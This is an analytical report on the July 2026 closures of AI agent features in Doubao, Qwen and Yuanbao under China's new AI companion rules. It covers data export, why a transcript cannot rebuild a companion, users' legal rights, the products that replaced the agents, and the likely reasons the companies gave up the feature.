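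Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba offered to move agents to another product. ByteDance pointed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, but only to create new agents. 虎嗅网 called this a migration plan that covered some data, but also reported that the memory of past conversations could not be moved. ByteDance's notice, as published by IT之家, includes no transfer option. In an article published on July 14, the day before the shutdown, and republished by 虎嗅网, a ByteDance employee said the team still had to work out how to migrate users' data.

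### How users could save an agent

Qwen had the better export tool, but Doubao gave users more time. Exporting a conversation from Qwen required version 6.12.9 or later of the app. Users opened the agent's page, tapped the button for more options at the top right and chose "export conversation".

Users had to save the agent's settings separately from the conversation, or they would lose the description that gave the agent its character. According to the steps in Alibaba's notice, which IT之家 published, they had to tap the agent's icon at the top left, choose "modify agent design", and then copy the text or take screenshots.

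Alibaba gave these steps only for agents that users had built themselves. Users attached to an official agent, or to one that another user had made public, could export their chats but apparently could not see the agent's instructions. They would have had to work out the character's settings from the way it talked.

Alibaba may have added the export function late. A July 1 report by 凤凰网科技 lists copying and screenshots as ways to save an agent, and export first appears in July 4 coverage, together with the version requirement. If Alibaba added it that week, users who had not updated the app would not have found it. The published steps do not specify the exported file's format or whether it contained the complete history.

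Doubao users could take screenshots or share a conversation as text. 虎嗅网 reported that on the eve of the shutdown, the app had no way to export a full history at once, so users had to scroll through and tick each message. One woman who had used her agent for more than a year expected to have tens of thousands of messages, and ticking 30,000 at one a second would take more than eight hours.

Some histories were longer still. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, said she and her Doubao boyfriend had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages in just over a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Ticking 200,000 messages at the same speed would take about 55 hours, which is possible over three months at more than half an hour a day. A Qwen user with an equally long history had six days after the July 4 notice, but may have needed only a few taps to save it.

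Doubao users could save their transcripts slowly, and Qwen users could export theirs before the deadline, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that people want the transcripts "and cannot have them". The conclusion is accurate for Qwen users who missed the deadline and close to accurate for Doubao users with very long histories.

The format also affected what users could do with saved conversations later. A screenshot keeps the look of a conversation, but the user has to convert the image to text before searching it or giving it to another chatbot. Neither screenshots nor text keep the agent's voice, which a user would have had to record while the agent was still replying.

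### Why a transcript does not restore an agent

A transcript contains what an agent said, but not the system that produced its replies. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (爱范儿, 2026), an article about Doubao's deadline and Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in the same week, divides a chatbot character into its settings, the underlying model, a memory system and safety rules. The company can change any of these in an update without the user knowing.

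Suppose the user who made Lan, the night-shift nurse, saved everything that Doubao allowed and now wants to rebuild her in another app.

**Settings** are the easiest part to move to a new app. The user pastes in Lan's old description: a dry, patient older sister who answers in short sentences. But apps usually add their own instructions, which users never see, so the same description can produce a chattier Lan.

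**Memory.** Companion apps generally store notes about the user or search old messages, then give the model a small selection along with the latest message, rather than having it reread a year of conversation before each reply. The transcript contains the messages those notes were based on, but not the notes or the method of choosing among them. If the old system had noted that Lan's user hated being called brave, the new system would have to find that remark among 30,000 messages.

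Another app may not have the voice that Lan used in Doubao, and a text file contains no audio from which to recreate it. ByteDance promised access to "agent information" and past conversations but did not specify in its published wording whether this included a cloned voice.

**Model.** Users can't export the model, because it belongs to the company and serves everyone who uses the app. Two models with the same settings and history will still write different replies. One might answer "bad day" with a joke, and the other with a list of suggestions. This is why users complained when companion apps switched to better models.

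**Safety rules** determine what the character may talk about. If the new app is stricter about romance or self-harm, Lan may change the subject where she used to listen.

The new app also has to fit the history into its model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. If messages average 20 Chinese characters, a history of 30,000 messages is 600,000 characters, the length of a long novel, and one of 200,000 messages is 4 million. A Chinese character usually takes half to one token, the unit models use to count text, so the longer history would be about 2 to 4 million tokens, too many for a model with a one-million-token window.

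The shorter history would fit, but it could be expensive to use. A person at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told 虎嗅网 that 100 million tokens of plain text chat used to cost a few tens of yuan. If the model read 500,000 tokens of history before every reply, 100 million tokens would last 200 replies. A heavy user could get through those in a day or two, which would cost about as much as Maoxiang's monthly subscription of 25 yuan, or more. Developers can lower the cost by reusing earlier computation, but they still have a reason to keep the history short. 虎嗅网 reports that some companion companies withdrew conversation memory from free users in 2026 to save money.

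A new service therefore has to shorten a long history. It can keep only the most recent messages, in which case Lan's record of how she and the user met is lost. It can summarise everything, which keeps the facts but loses her phrasing. Or it can search the full transcript for relevant passages each time, which preserves the original wording but fails when the search misses them.

A good transcript is still useful because language models imitate examples well. A few hundred of Lan's best replies would probably bring a new model closer to her style than the settings alone could. Whether that is close enough depends on what the user wanted from the agent. Someone who built a strict English examiner may need only the settings, since another model can correct grammar in much the same way. With a companion, the user may notice even a small difference in tone.

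Character.AI's users faced the same problem. 爱范儿 reported that if the company found no buyer and closed, users could still export their data, but the company had not promised that their characters could continue on another service.

### What users could claim under Chinese law

Chinese law gave users a stronger claim to a copy of their data than the notices suggested, but no right to keep an agent running. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about an identifiable person, which includes most of what a user typed. It probably also covers the agent's replies about the user's life, although the law does not deal with chatbots specifically.

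**Copying.** Article 45 requires companies to promptly give people a copy of their personal information if they ask for it. A Doubao user could therefore have asked ByteDance for their whole chat history instead of ticking thousands of messages. Article 50 requires companies to set up a convenient way of handling such requests and to explain any refusal, and users can sue if a company refuses. ByteDance might have replied that users could already save their chats in the app. A court would have to decide whether that was convenient enough for someone with 30,000 messages.

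The right did not depend on the deadlines in the notices. If the data had not yet been deleted, a Qwen user who missed July 10 could still have asked Alibaba for a copy, and Doubao users could have done the same with ByteDance after October 15. But without a published deletion date, users could not know whether any data was left to request.

Article 45 also lets people ask a company to transfer their personal information to another company, under conditions set by the regulator. China's network data security regulations, in force since January 2025, list those conditions. The company must be able to verify who is asking, and the data must be information that the user agreed to provide or that the company collected under a contract. The transfer must be technically feasible and must not harm other people's rights.

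A user could have used this right to move a conversation history to another service, but that service would have had no duty to build an agent from it. The right does not cover the model or the memory software, because they are not the user's personal information.

The Interim Measures require providers to let users copy their conversation history. The Next Web writes that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them, which seems correct only for moving an agent to another service. The copying requirement took effect on July 15, too late for users of Yuanbao's agents and for those whose Qwen agents closed on July 10. The older right under the Personal Information Protection Law applied to all of these users.

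Article 47 requires a company to delete personal information on its own initiative when it stops providing a service or no longer needs the data for its original purpose. If it does not, the user can demand deletion. This helps explain why Alibaba referred to the law when it announced the deletion. Users therefore had little legal basis for asking a company to keep their agents' data indefinitely.

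ByteDance could argue that it had closed only a feature and that the Doubao service continued. It would still need another purpose for keeping the conversations. Letting users save them is a reasonable purpose for the three months up to October 15, but not afterwards.

The article sets no number of days for deletion, and it has two exceptions. A company may keep data for as long as another law requires. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, though these logs need not contain the text of a chat. A company may also keep data if deleting it is technically difficult, which might apply to some backup copies. In both cases, the company may only store and protect the data.

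Deleting a conversation also does not undo any training a company has already done with it, and the published wording of the three notices does not cover this. The Volcano Engine employee said companies had been happy to offer free chat in exchange for user data to train their models.

### What happened on October 15

The deadline was still in place in mid-October, when 爱范儿 reminded Doubao users of it in the article on Character.AI. The article appeared at noon on October 15 but described the deadline as "tomorrow", so the writer had probably finished it the day before. ByteDance had said it would act "after" October 15, so users should have had all of that day to save their chats.

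There appears to be no published report of what ByteDance did next, and no sign of an extension. Any extension would have had to come at the last minute and would probably have attracted coverage, so access most likely ended as planned. It is much harder to tell whether ByteDance has deleted the data, because the conversations would disappear from the app whether the company erased them or only hid them. Users of Qwen and Yuanbao can't see the difference either.

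## What stayed in service after the agents were removed?

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed tool agents along with companion agents, but kept the general assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao running. Their separate products for office work also continued, and the largest grew quickly. By late November all three companies had released or were testing personal agents, assistants that remember a user long term and can start a conversation themselves.

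### The general assistants

The companies' notices covered only the agent features. On July 16, a Doubao user could still ask the app for a recipe or have it correct an essay. The assistants also kept gaining functions. Tencent released a version of Yuanbao for Huawei's HarmonyOS on September 24, with voice calls, photo translation, writing help and document reading, according to a promotional article on National Business Daily's site. Users kept their past conversations with the assistant whichever account they logged in with, whereas Tencent had told agent users in June that it would clear their conversations with agents.

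The assistants could do some of what the tool agents had done. A user who had saved the settings of an agent that acted as a strict English examiner could paste them into an ordinary chat, but the chat would not have the agent's voice or separate memory.

Yuanbao stayed in service, but with a much smaller budget. On November 18 Tencent's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), said on an earnings call that Yuanbao had not met the company's original expectations and that Tencent had cut spending on it sharply. *元宝退？WorkBuddy进*, a contributor's column in 钛媒体, reports that Tencent would now concentrate on improving the product and that its monthly users were still growing. Daily use, however, had dropped steeply earlier in the year. Tencent claimed more than 50 million daily users at Spring Festival, when it spent heavily on cash gifts, but QuestMobile counted fewer than 10 million by the end of March,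 as the business outlet 字母榜 (2026) reports in *元宝将杀入个人智能体大战*.

Lau spoke more than four months after Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents, and the reported remarks do not mention the agents. The remarks show how little priority Yuanbao had by the autumn, but they are only weak evidence about the decision in June.

### What happened to the tool agents

Lin, the Southern Metropolis Daily reporter, described the removal as 一刀切 ("one cut of the knife"), a phrase for treating different cases alike. The article noted that the Interim Measures exclude tools that offer no sustained emotional interaction, but neither Alibaba nor Tencent had told Lin whether the removed tools would return.

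The notices National Business Daily published support this description, since ByteDance and Alibaba each ended the entire agent feature. Even an official translation agent with almost no personality was due to close.

Just Security instead reports that the companies removed characters that existed "purely for companionship" and left general-purpose features alone. This is right about the general assistants, but the removed agents also included tutors and writing aids, as China Economic Review noted. Just Security's account omits these agents, among them a character that taught English.

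There appear to be no reports that any company had restored the tool agents or official characters by the end of November. A full relaunch would probably have made the news, as the closure did, but Alibaba or ByteDance could have restored a few official tutors without attracting attention.

Alibaba did introduce products that serve some of the same purposes. At its cloud conference on September 22, it presented Qwen agents for finance, work and health. 字母榜 also calls these "tool agents", but uses the term differently here, for software that carries out a task in a temporary workspace when the user asks and has no long-term memory. These agents work autonomously for a narrow purpose, and users don't role-play with them.

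A closer substitute came on October 25, when Alibaba announced a function called "My apps" (我的应用). Users describe what they need, and the system builds a small application, sets up its database and puts it online, according to IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026). As with the old agents, users don't need to program and can share what they make. Someone who had built a vocabulary drill in Qwen could probably build a better one this way, because the app could record every word they got wrong. However, they would have no examiner to talk to. Access was still by invitation, and users had to queue for it.

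### Products for office work

Tencent's WorkBuddy is a workspace where autonomous agents carry out office tasks. Tencent (2026) announced in June that people and agents could work on the same file in Tencent Docs, and that agents could look up what was said in a recorded meeting. 钛媒体 reports that finance staff at the company 联通华盛 give WorkBuddy spreadsheets from different regions and rules for matching the entries, and that one employee can organise a month's data in about two hours.

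Tencent released WorkBuddy's phone app on July 18, three days after the rules took effect. The app lets users start a task on their computer remotely, as IT之家's *腾讯 WorkBuddy 正式版 App 发布，安卓 / iOS / 鸿蒙三端同步上线* (2026) reports. For example, someone on a train could dictate an instruction for their office computer to start on.

By November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and annualized revenue of more than $500 million, based on the latest seven days. It processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million for each daily user. This is far more text than a person could type or read, because agents generally reprocess documents and earlier results at every step of a job.

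ByteDance added an import function to 豆包工作 (Doubao Work) on October 14. According to 凤凰网科技, users could bring in past conversations, saved instructions, projects and "work memory" from ChatGPT, Claude Code and other products, then continue an old conversation with its context intact. Caixin put daily use of Doubao's office product at more than 8 million people in November.

The next day was the last day Doubao users could open their old agents. ByteDance had offered them only screenshots and shared text. The import function shows that the company could move a conversation and its context from one AI product to another, at least for work. Such a function would not have reproduced a companion's voice or manner, but it might have spared users from ticking thousands of messages by hand.

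Alibaba combined three of its agent products into an office version of Qwen and opened it for public testing on August 3, according to National Business Daily. Tencent moved the team behind QClaw, another of its agents, into WorkBuddy and planned to shut QClaw down by the end of 2026.

The exclusion for work assistants appears to cover WorkBuddy and its competitors. Matching entries in a spreadsheet involves no emotional care or companionship, and remembering a project for months does not by itself bring a service under the Interim Measures. But the exclusion depends on how the service interacts with people, so calling a product a work assistant would not exempt it if it regularly gave users emotional support, such as consoling them about their marriages.

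An agent that only translated would probably have qualified for the same exclusion, so the text of the rules can't fully explain why Tencent kept WorkBuddy but closed Yuanbao's tool agents.

### The new personal agents

Interest in personal agents grew quickly after Meta released one called Muse on September 8. An ordinary chat assistant mostly answers when asked and stops when the conversation ends. 杨 (2026), in *腾讯Personal Agent产品“元宝助手”曝光*, explains that a personal agent is meant to remember the user's preferences and unfinished tasks, and to keep working in the background. 字母榜 uses a stricter definition, which also requires each user's agent to have its own virtual computer in the cloud and to be able to work 24 hours a day.

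| Product | First public sign | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaodou (小豆), ByteDance | Press reports, September 29 | Released November 24 as a separate app, by invitation |
| Qwen Go (千问Go！), Alibaba | Company statement of plans, September 22 | Announced October 13 inside the Qwen app; some functions by invitation |
| Yuanbao Assistant (元宝助手), Tencent | Press report, September 30 | Unreleased; reportedly recruiting testers under the name Xiaoyuan (小元) |
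| Xiaowei (小微), Tencent | In testing by September | Running inside WeChat |

**Xiaodou** is the clearest case of a released product that keeps a long-term memory of its user. When a reviewer for 爱范儿 logged in with an existing Doubao account, the "About you" page already listed their copywriting, tests of AI products and recent experiments with simulated cloth. Some details about the reviewer's job were wrong, but users can correct the page by telling Xiaodou what to change.

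Xiaodou can also use contacts, call logs, text messages, the calendar and location, with permission. It suggests things the user might want, follows up on tasks for weeks, and makes phone calls. In a 54-second call to a restaurant, it introduced itself as AI, said it was recording, and found out the reviewer did not need a reservation.

It is unclear from published accounts whether Xiaodou's memory includes anything from the agents ByteDance closed in July. Doubao had kept each agent's memory separate, so it may not. A user who returned in November could find that Xiaodou had their job and hobbies in its memory but no record of the companion they had talked to every night.

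ByteDance calls Xiaodou an exploratory product and plans to gradually add its functions to the main Doubao app. That would make long-term memory and unprompted messages available to several hundred million people.

**Qwen Go** is more clearly built for errands. *阿里千问将推出Personal Agent千问Go* (陈, 2026), published before the launch, lists insurance-style claims on orders, car maintenance, sports bookings and price comparisons among its tasks. *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」* (申) describes a demonstration in which a user wanted compensation for a delayed flight but had forgotten which one it was. Qwen Go identified the flight by checking four orders with four airlines, then turned down a 70-yuan voucher and argued with customer service until the airline paid 70 yuan in cash.

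Alibaba announced 千问Go！, a personal AI assistant, on Qwen's official account on October 13, according to 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026). On October 25, the version that operates a phone or computer in the cloud was still open only to invited users.

**Yuanbao Assistant** is known mainly from leaks. On October 12, IT之家's *消息称腾讯将推出“元宝助手”App，布局Personal Agent赛道* (2026) cited a report by the outlet 读佳 that Tencent was developing it as a separate app with its own permissions and a long-term memory of the user. On November 28, AI普瑞斯's *豆包小豆还热乎，元宝“小元”又来了* (2026) described a leaked invitation to test "Xiaoyuan", probably the same product under a new name. Applicants had to fill in a questionnaire, and only a small number would be accepted.

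Given the cuts to Yuanbao, it is unclear how much Tencent will spend on this. Xiaowei may matter more to the company. It had over 30 million daily users by the third quarter, and Lau expected opening it to everyone on WeChat to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had at the start of the year. Caixin counts Xiaowei as a personal agent, but 字母榜 does not, because Xiaowei doesn't give each user a permanent cloud computer.

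### Can an ordinary assistant become a companion?

Xiaodou can probably take the place of the removed agents for some people. It has a name, a fairly consistent manner and a memory of the user, which were much of what made the old agents feel like particular people. It can also contact the user first.

The reviewer for 爱范儿 asked Xiaodou to help with sleep. They agreed on a bedtime of 11:30, exercise three times a week and a report every Monday morning. No fitness tracker was connected, so Xiaodou suggested that the reviewer briefly describe their sleep and exercise aloud each day.

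Suppose a woman sets up the same plan and one night tells Xiaodou that she is awake because her husband has moved out. Xiaodou replies kindly and stores the information. At the next check-in, it asks whether she slept and how she is coping. A month later, she talks to it about the separation every night before bed. She never wrote a character description or asked for company, and each conversation began as part of the plan she had set up.

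The leaked invitation for Xiaoyuan comes close to advertising emotional support. It describes an assistant that does more than chat and will "proactively care" (主动关心) about the user. The phrase may be marketing language for little more than weather reminders, but a company that promises care will find it harder to argue that it didn't intend its assistant to provide emotional support.

Users may form fewer attachments to these assistants than they did to the old agents. Users of companion agents often designed the character themselves and spent months correcting it, whereas Xiaodou's personality comes from ByteDance. The published demonstrations are mostly about refunds, restaurants and prices. AI普瑞斯 tried several of these products, hardly used them afterwards, and wondered whether people needed a personal agent at all. Companies can also train an assistant to keep some distance when a user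 becomes attached.

Even so, if one in a thousand of Doubao's 382 million monthly users came to rely on the assistant for company, that would be 382,000 people.

Whether the Interim Measures would then apply depends on whether Xiaodou imitates a person and provides sustained emotional interaction. ByteDance could argue that using a friendly tone is not imitating a person. That argument is convincing for software that compares refrigerator prices, but less convincing for a named assistant that asks about someone's marriage every evening.

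If the rules did apply, ByteDance could still offer Xiaodou to adults, with the same safeguards as any other companion. The two-hour reminder would do very little, because people may use a personal agent for only a few minutes at a time throughout the day. The woman could depend heavily on Xiaodou and never see the reminder.

The user threshold for a safety assessment would also be hard to apply to Doubao. Counting all its users would mean treating a general assistant as a companion service because a small minority use it as one. To count only that minority, ByteDance would have to identify them by examining how people talk to the assistant about their private lives.

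The old agent feature made users who wanted an AI companion easier to find. Someone who wanted an AI boyfriend usually had to choose one or describe him on a settings page, and the company could check that description before the first conversation. In a general assistant, the same relationship can develop without any settings, or a user can ask for it in the chat. The published shutdown notices did not cover such requests.

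## Why did the companies remove the features instead of adapting them?

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent gave no detailed public reason for removing the agents. The most likely explanation is that the new rules made the agents expensive to supervise and a risk to the main apps, while the agents earned little. The most direct evidence for this comes from one unnamed ByteDance employee. Accounts of what happened inside Alibaba and Tencent are mostly inference.

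A good explanation has to account for four facts. Three rivals acted within weeks of each other, and they removed tool agents as well as companions. ByteDance kept Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and other companion companies stayed open. None of the explanations that people have offered accounts for all four equally well:

| Explanation | Three rivals acted within weeks | Tool agents went too | Maoxiang stayed | Companion firms stayed open |
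|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished safety assessments | Well | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Missing standards | Well | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Cost of supervising user-made agents | Well | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protecting the main app | Well | Partly | Well | Well |
| Computing costs | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Moving users to a paid app | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Poorly |

### Did the rules cause the shutdown?

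A ByteDance employee told the newspaper Economic Observer (in an article republished by 虎嗅网) that the Interim Measures were the direct reason for closing Doubao's agents. The employee said the compliance requirements were extremely high and the risk was too great.

Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba answered Caixin's questions about the decision. By the evening of July 4, Lü could no longer find the shutdown notices on the relevant pages of the Doubao and Qwen apps, but a person with knowledge of the matter confirmed that the closures were going ahead.

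News organisations were more definite. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reported on July 16 that the rules had prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable the features. The Next Web wrote that Chinese state media had confirmed that the motive was compliance, but that is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies.

Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told the South China Morning Post that current agents were "not yet mature" and that the policy put safety, practical use and standardisation first, according to The Next Web. The ministry is one of the five bodies that issued the rules. The comment describes the government's priorities but does not show how the companies reached their decision.

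### Unfinished safety assessments

A person who works on content safety for AI products told 李 that the new rules called for fresh safety assessments, and that the big companies removed their agents because they had not finished the assessments. This explanation fits the timing, because each company would first have had to separate agent users from everyone else in the app.

However, the rules do not expressly say that a regulator must approve the report before a service can run. Maoxiang also needed an assessment because it was well above the threshold of 100,000 monthly users. It averaged 257,000 daily users in May, according to a ranking by the data firm AIGCRank cited by Economic Observer. ByteDance may have found a single-purpose app easier to assess, but it evidently did not consider the requirement a reason to close all its companion services.

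Unfinished assessments could explain why the companies shut down the agents in July, but they are a poor explanation for why there were still no reports of a return in late November. If the companies had only run out of time, they could have brought the agents back once the assessments were done. Some early coverage did expect the closures to be temporary. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) called them a "suspension", and Trivium China treated Alibaba's the same way.

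### Missing standards

Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "inclusive and prudent" regulation that varies with a service's type and risk level. 吕 pointed out that the authorities had not published the standards or plans for implementing this when ByteDance and Alibaba announced their closures. Companies therefore had no official way to tell a low-risk agent from a high-risk one.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that high compliance costs and uncertain risk were the core reasons for the removals. People disagree about what counts as emotional, Xue said, and companies would rather stop an entire service than risk breaking the rules. Xue was not speaking for the companies, but this is a good explanation for the loss of the tool agents, because a company that cannot tell what the rules cover can be sure of complying only by removing everything they might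 cover.

The companies could have tried to adapt the agents by taking out the riskiest parts. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that the agents' removal was closely connected to their long-term memory and fixed personas. Together these can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

Memory and persona were also most of what made an agent worth having. The English examiner would forget which mistakes a student kept making if it lost its memory, and without its persona it would be the ordinary assistant with a saved instruction to correct English. An adapted agent might have met the rules but disappointed its users.

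Uncertainty about which services the rules cover matters less for a companion app. A company that offers AI boyfriends knows it is covered and can build its whole product around the safeguards, though it still has to guess how strictly a regulator will interpret them.

Huang Wenhong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Science and Technology Daily that custom agents had a future under the rules. Huang expected platforms to sort agents by type and risk and to review them before publication. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could have done this, but it would have taken a lot of work.

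### The cost of supervising user-made agents

The ByteDance employee told Economic Observer that an app with hundreds of millions of users had a huge number of user-made agents with very different purposes, and that the company would struggle to review them both before and during use. Removing them ahead of the deadline was the cheapest way overall to avoid the risk, the employee said. The employee added that tool agents were part of the problem, because some users had romances with agents meant for practising a spoken language.

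吕 had reported the same argument ten days earlier in almost the same words, attributing it to unnamed people in the industry. The two accounts may share a source, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

A company of ByteDance's size could have managed to check the agents' settings. Doubao had more than 8 million agents in 2024. At one minute each, about 800 reviewers could have checked 8 million in a month, and software could have reduced the work considerably. The number had probably grown by 2026, but many of the agents were probably no longer in use.

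Conversations are harder to supervise than settings, because an agent can become a companion without its settings changing. ByteDance would have needed software to look for signs of attachment or distress, and staff to examine the cases it flagged. Suppose users had 5 million conversations with agents each day and the software flagged one in 100. At ten minutes per case, the company would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If the software flagged one in 1,000, the company would need about 100 people, but the software would probably miss more users in trouble.

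These figures are only illustrative, and the employee gave none. But an entrepreneur who had run a companion app for more than two years also told Economic Observer that several layers of filtering plus human review would raise costs sharply. The entrepreneur, who had closed the company in 2025, before the rules existed, sympathised with the decision to remove the agents.

Alibaba's timetable partly fits this explanation. The company set the earlier deadline for humanlike and user-made agents, which were the hardest to supervise. But it was due to remove official tool agents too, five days later, although it could have checked those once and prevented any changes. Perhaps Alibaba worried that users would grow attached to them anyway. It may also have seen little point in keeping a separate section for a few translators and tutors when the ordinary assistant could already translate and teach.

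Maoxiang also lets users make their own agents, so ByteDance did not consider user-made agents impossible to supervise. Supervision is simpler there because the app is much smaller and people use it for its characters. ByteDance can apply the same safeguards to everyone without first working out who wants companionship and who wants help with an essay.

### Protecting the main app

An AI compliance researcher suggested to 李 that ByteDance may have moved companion agents to Maoxiang so that any problems with them would not affect Doubao.

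He Qianggao, a lawyer at the firm 简深, told Economic Observer that ordinary generative AI and humanlike companions come under different regulatory requirements, so a company that puts both in one app needs a single risk-control system that meets two sets of standards. He called physically separating the two the cleanest solution available.

If a 15-year-old got past Doubao's age check and started a relationship with an AI boyfriend, a regulator could order ByteDance to suspend new registrations, or an app store could remove the app. A sensible regulator might close only the agent feature, but ByteDance could not count on that. Keeping the feature would therefore risk an app with 345 million monthly users, most of whom had probably never wanted an AI companion. If the same thing happened on Maoxiang, Doubao could continue operating as before.

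Alibaba and Tencent had the same reason to protect their assistants, so the three companies could have reached similar decisions without coordinating. Companies that make only companion apps have no larger assistant to protect. The argument is weaker for tool agents, which put the main app at risk only if users turn them into companions.

Separating Maoxiang from Doubao protects Doubao better than it protects ByteDance. The company remains responsible for what happens on Maoxiang, and Just Security notes that regulators can summon a provider's legal representative after a significant safety incident. A scandal on Maoxiang would also damage ByteDance's reputation.

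Separation also doesn't make a companion safer for the person using it. 吕 reported that users could still build humanlike agents on Maoxiang and on Coze (扣子), ByteDance's workbench for developing agents. Some users complained that ByteDance had moved the agents without solving the compliance problem.

Analysts who spoke to Lv expected other companies to move high-risk companion features into separate apps as well. An executive at a large technology company, who had spent about six months studying companion businesses, told Economic Observer that the company would offer only tools in China and sell companionship abroad.

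### The 2026 crackdown on AI misuse

The companies had recent reason to take the threat of penalties seriously. On April 30, the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Its targets included disinformation and violations of minors' rights. Officials would also check whether companies had registered their large models and had proper safety reviews.

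Shanghai's internet regulator published some of the first results. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that between May 13 and June 26, the regulator had 17 major platforms conduct internal reviews and take down more than 14,000 agents. The platforms also removed or blocked more than 4.87 million pieces of content and closed over 18,000 accounts. The number of agents was about five times as high as in a similar campaign a year earlier, when Shanghai reported about 2,700, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

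The published total does not show how many of these agents were companions. National Business Daily's examples are agents on MiniMax's platform for gambling and for "undressing" people in photographs, which would have been illegal even without the Interim Measures. The regulator's briefings are more relevant. In them, it explained the new rules to nearly 100 important platforms and pressed companies to strictly verify minors' identities and guard against emotional dependence and manipulative sales tactics.

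ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are based in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, so Shanghai's office is not their home regulator. It may still have briefed them, since the press reports do not list the platforms it briefed. Regulators could also have privately urged the three companies to remove their agents. But the ByteDance employee described the removal as the company's own choice and did not mention an order.

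On July 6, the CAC reported action against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents nationwide, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). This total is easy to confuse with Shanghai's 14,000, which covered only agents. The two offices probably used different counting methods, since otherwise Shanghai would account for nearly the whole national total.

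In its statement, the CAC cited Alibaba as an example of good practice and credited it with better keyword blocking and digital fingerprint matching, according to a summary in *人工智能月刊*, a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The CAC planned to focus the second phase on problems including impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. Role-play agents could easily have been involved in all three.

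The campaign continued after the agents closed. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that authorities had acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps by September 1, but it does not single out companion services.

Southern Metropolis Daily also tested several companion apps, including EchoMe, 筑梦岛 (Zhumengdao) and 喵呜小手机, and found that users could skip the mode for minors with one tap. The apps had sexualised preset characters and suggestive conversations, and some charged users to unlock intimate scenes. 付 and 冯 report that after the newspaper published its findings, local regulators intervened and several of the platforms strengthened their identity and age checks.

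Although these tests did not cover Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao, they showed the large companies what publicity to expect if a reporter found a child talking to an AI boyfriend in one of their apps. But the platforms that made changes showed that a company could respond to serious failings by improving its checks.

### Computing costs and low revenue

The agents may also have cost more than they were worth. Unnamed analysts told 鲍 that casual chats with humanlike characters used a lot of computing power and had little commercial value. Users could talk to their agents on Doubao for free until ByteDance introduced a professional version of the app.

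Text chat alone probably had a modest cost per user. A devoted user who sends 200 messages a day, with the model reading and writing 5,000 tokens for each, would use 30 million tokens a month. At 50 yuan per 100 million tokens, in line with earlier prices for text chat, that user would cost the company 15 yuan a month. A million such users would cost 180 million yuan a year, which is noticeable but which ByteDance could afford.

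Voice and images make AI companions more expensive to provide. A person at ByteDance's cloud business told Economic Observer that costs had risen steeply in 2026 as companies added these functions.

The weakness of companion agents was how little they earned. High computing use alone does not put these companies off a product. Tencent has kept investing in WorkBuddy, which processes about ten times as many tokens for each daily user as the devoted user in this example needs.

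The entrepreneur who closed a companion company had found it hard to make money even abroad. The app had about 100,000 monthly users, whose subscriptions roughly covered advertising but not staff and development. A product that followed the rules also had to turn away people who wanted pornography. Among the remaining users, who wanted role-play or comfort, at most about 30% came back the next day, and few were keen to pay.

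Companies can reduce such costs at any time by limiting free messages or charging for them, and some users asked for a paid option. Cost therefore helps explain why the companies did not spend more on saving the agents, but not why they had to remove them by July 15. 宋 and 温 report that when ByteDance began charging for some Doubao functions in late June, it focused on office work and other complex tasks.

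### Did ByteDance want to move users to a paid app?

Some users suspected that ByteDance had closed Doubao's agents to push people towards Maoxiang, which sells subscriptions. ByteDance stood to benefit if they moved, and it recommended Maoxiang in its shutdown notice.

But ByteDance made the move unattractive for the users most likely to pay, because it did not offer to transfer the memory of their conversations. Someone with a year of conversations in Doubao would have had a strong reason to subscribe if their companion could come along. ByteDance could also have charged for agents inside Doubao, where people were already attached to them.

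The potential income was small for a company of ByteDance's size. If 100,000 people had moved and paid 25 yuan a month, Maoxiang would have gained 30 million yuan a year before costs. The theory also does not explain why Alibaba and Tencent closed their agents. ByteDance may have welcomed extra subscribers, but they were probably not why it removed the features.

### Why other companion apps stayed open

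Companion companies had much more to lose by closing. MiniMax's companion app 星野 (Xingye) averaged 301,000 daily users in May, slightly more than Maoxiang. MiniMax told Economic Observer that it had a plan to comply with the Interim Measures and did not intend to change its business much. Another companion company, which 李 does not name, also planned to strengthen its compliance and keep operating.

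Shanghai's regulator had singled out MiniMax during the campaign, but the company kept its companion agents, so pressure from regulators was not enough to make a company abandon them. MiniMax had a product worth adapting, whereas ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could remove their companion features and keep almost everything else in their apps.

However, an app can stay open without following the rules. Just Security warns that users may move to smaller apps that put off complying. Some companies may have decided that regulators would get to Doubao first.

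NetEase Cloud Music's Miaoshi is an exception because it was a separate companion app and still closed. The closing date, July 14, suggests that the new rules played a part. But NetEase called the closure a normal business adjustment, which may also be true, since a music company could have had good commercial reasons to drop a companion app. If Miaoshi was already struggling, even a moderate increase in compliance costs could have been enough to end it.

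## How did users respond to losing their agents?

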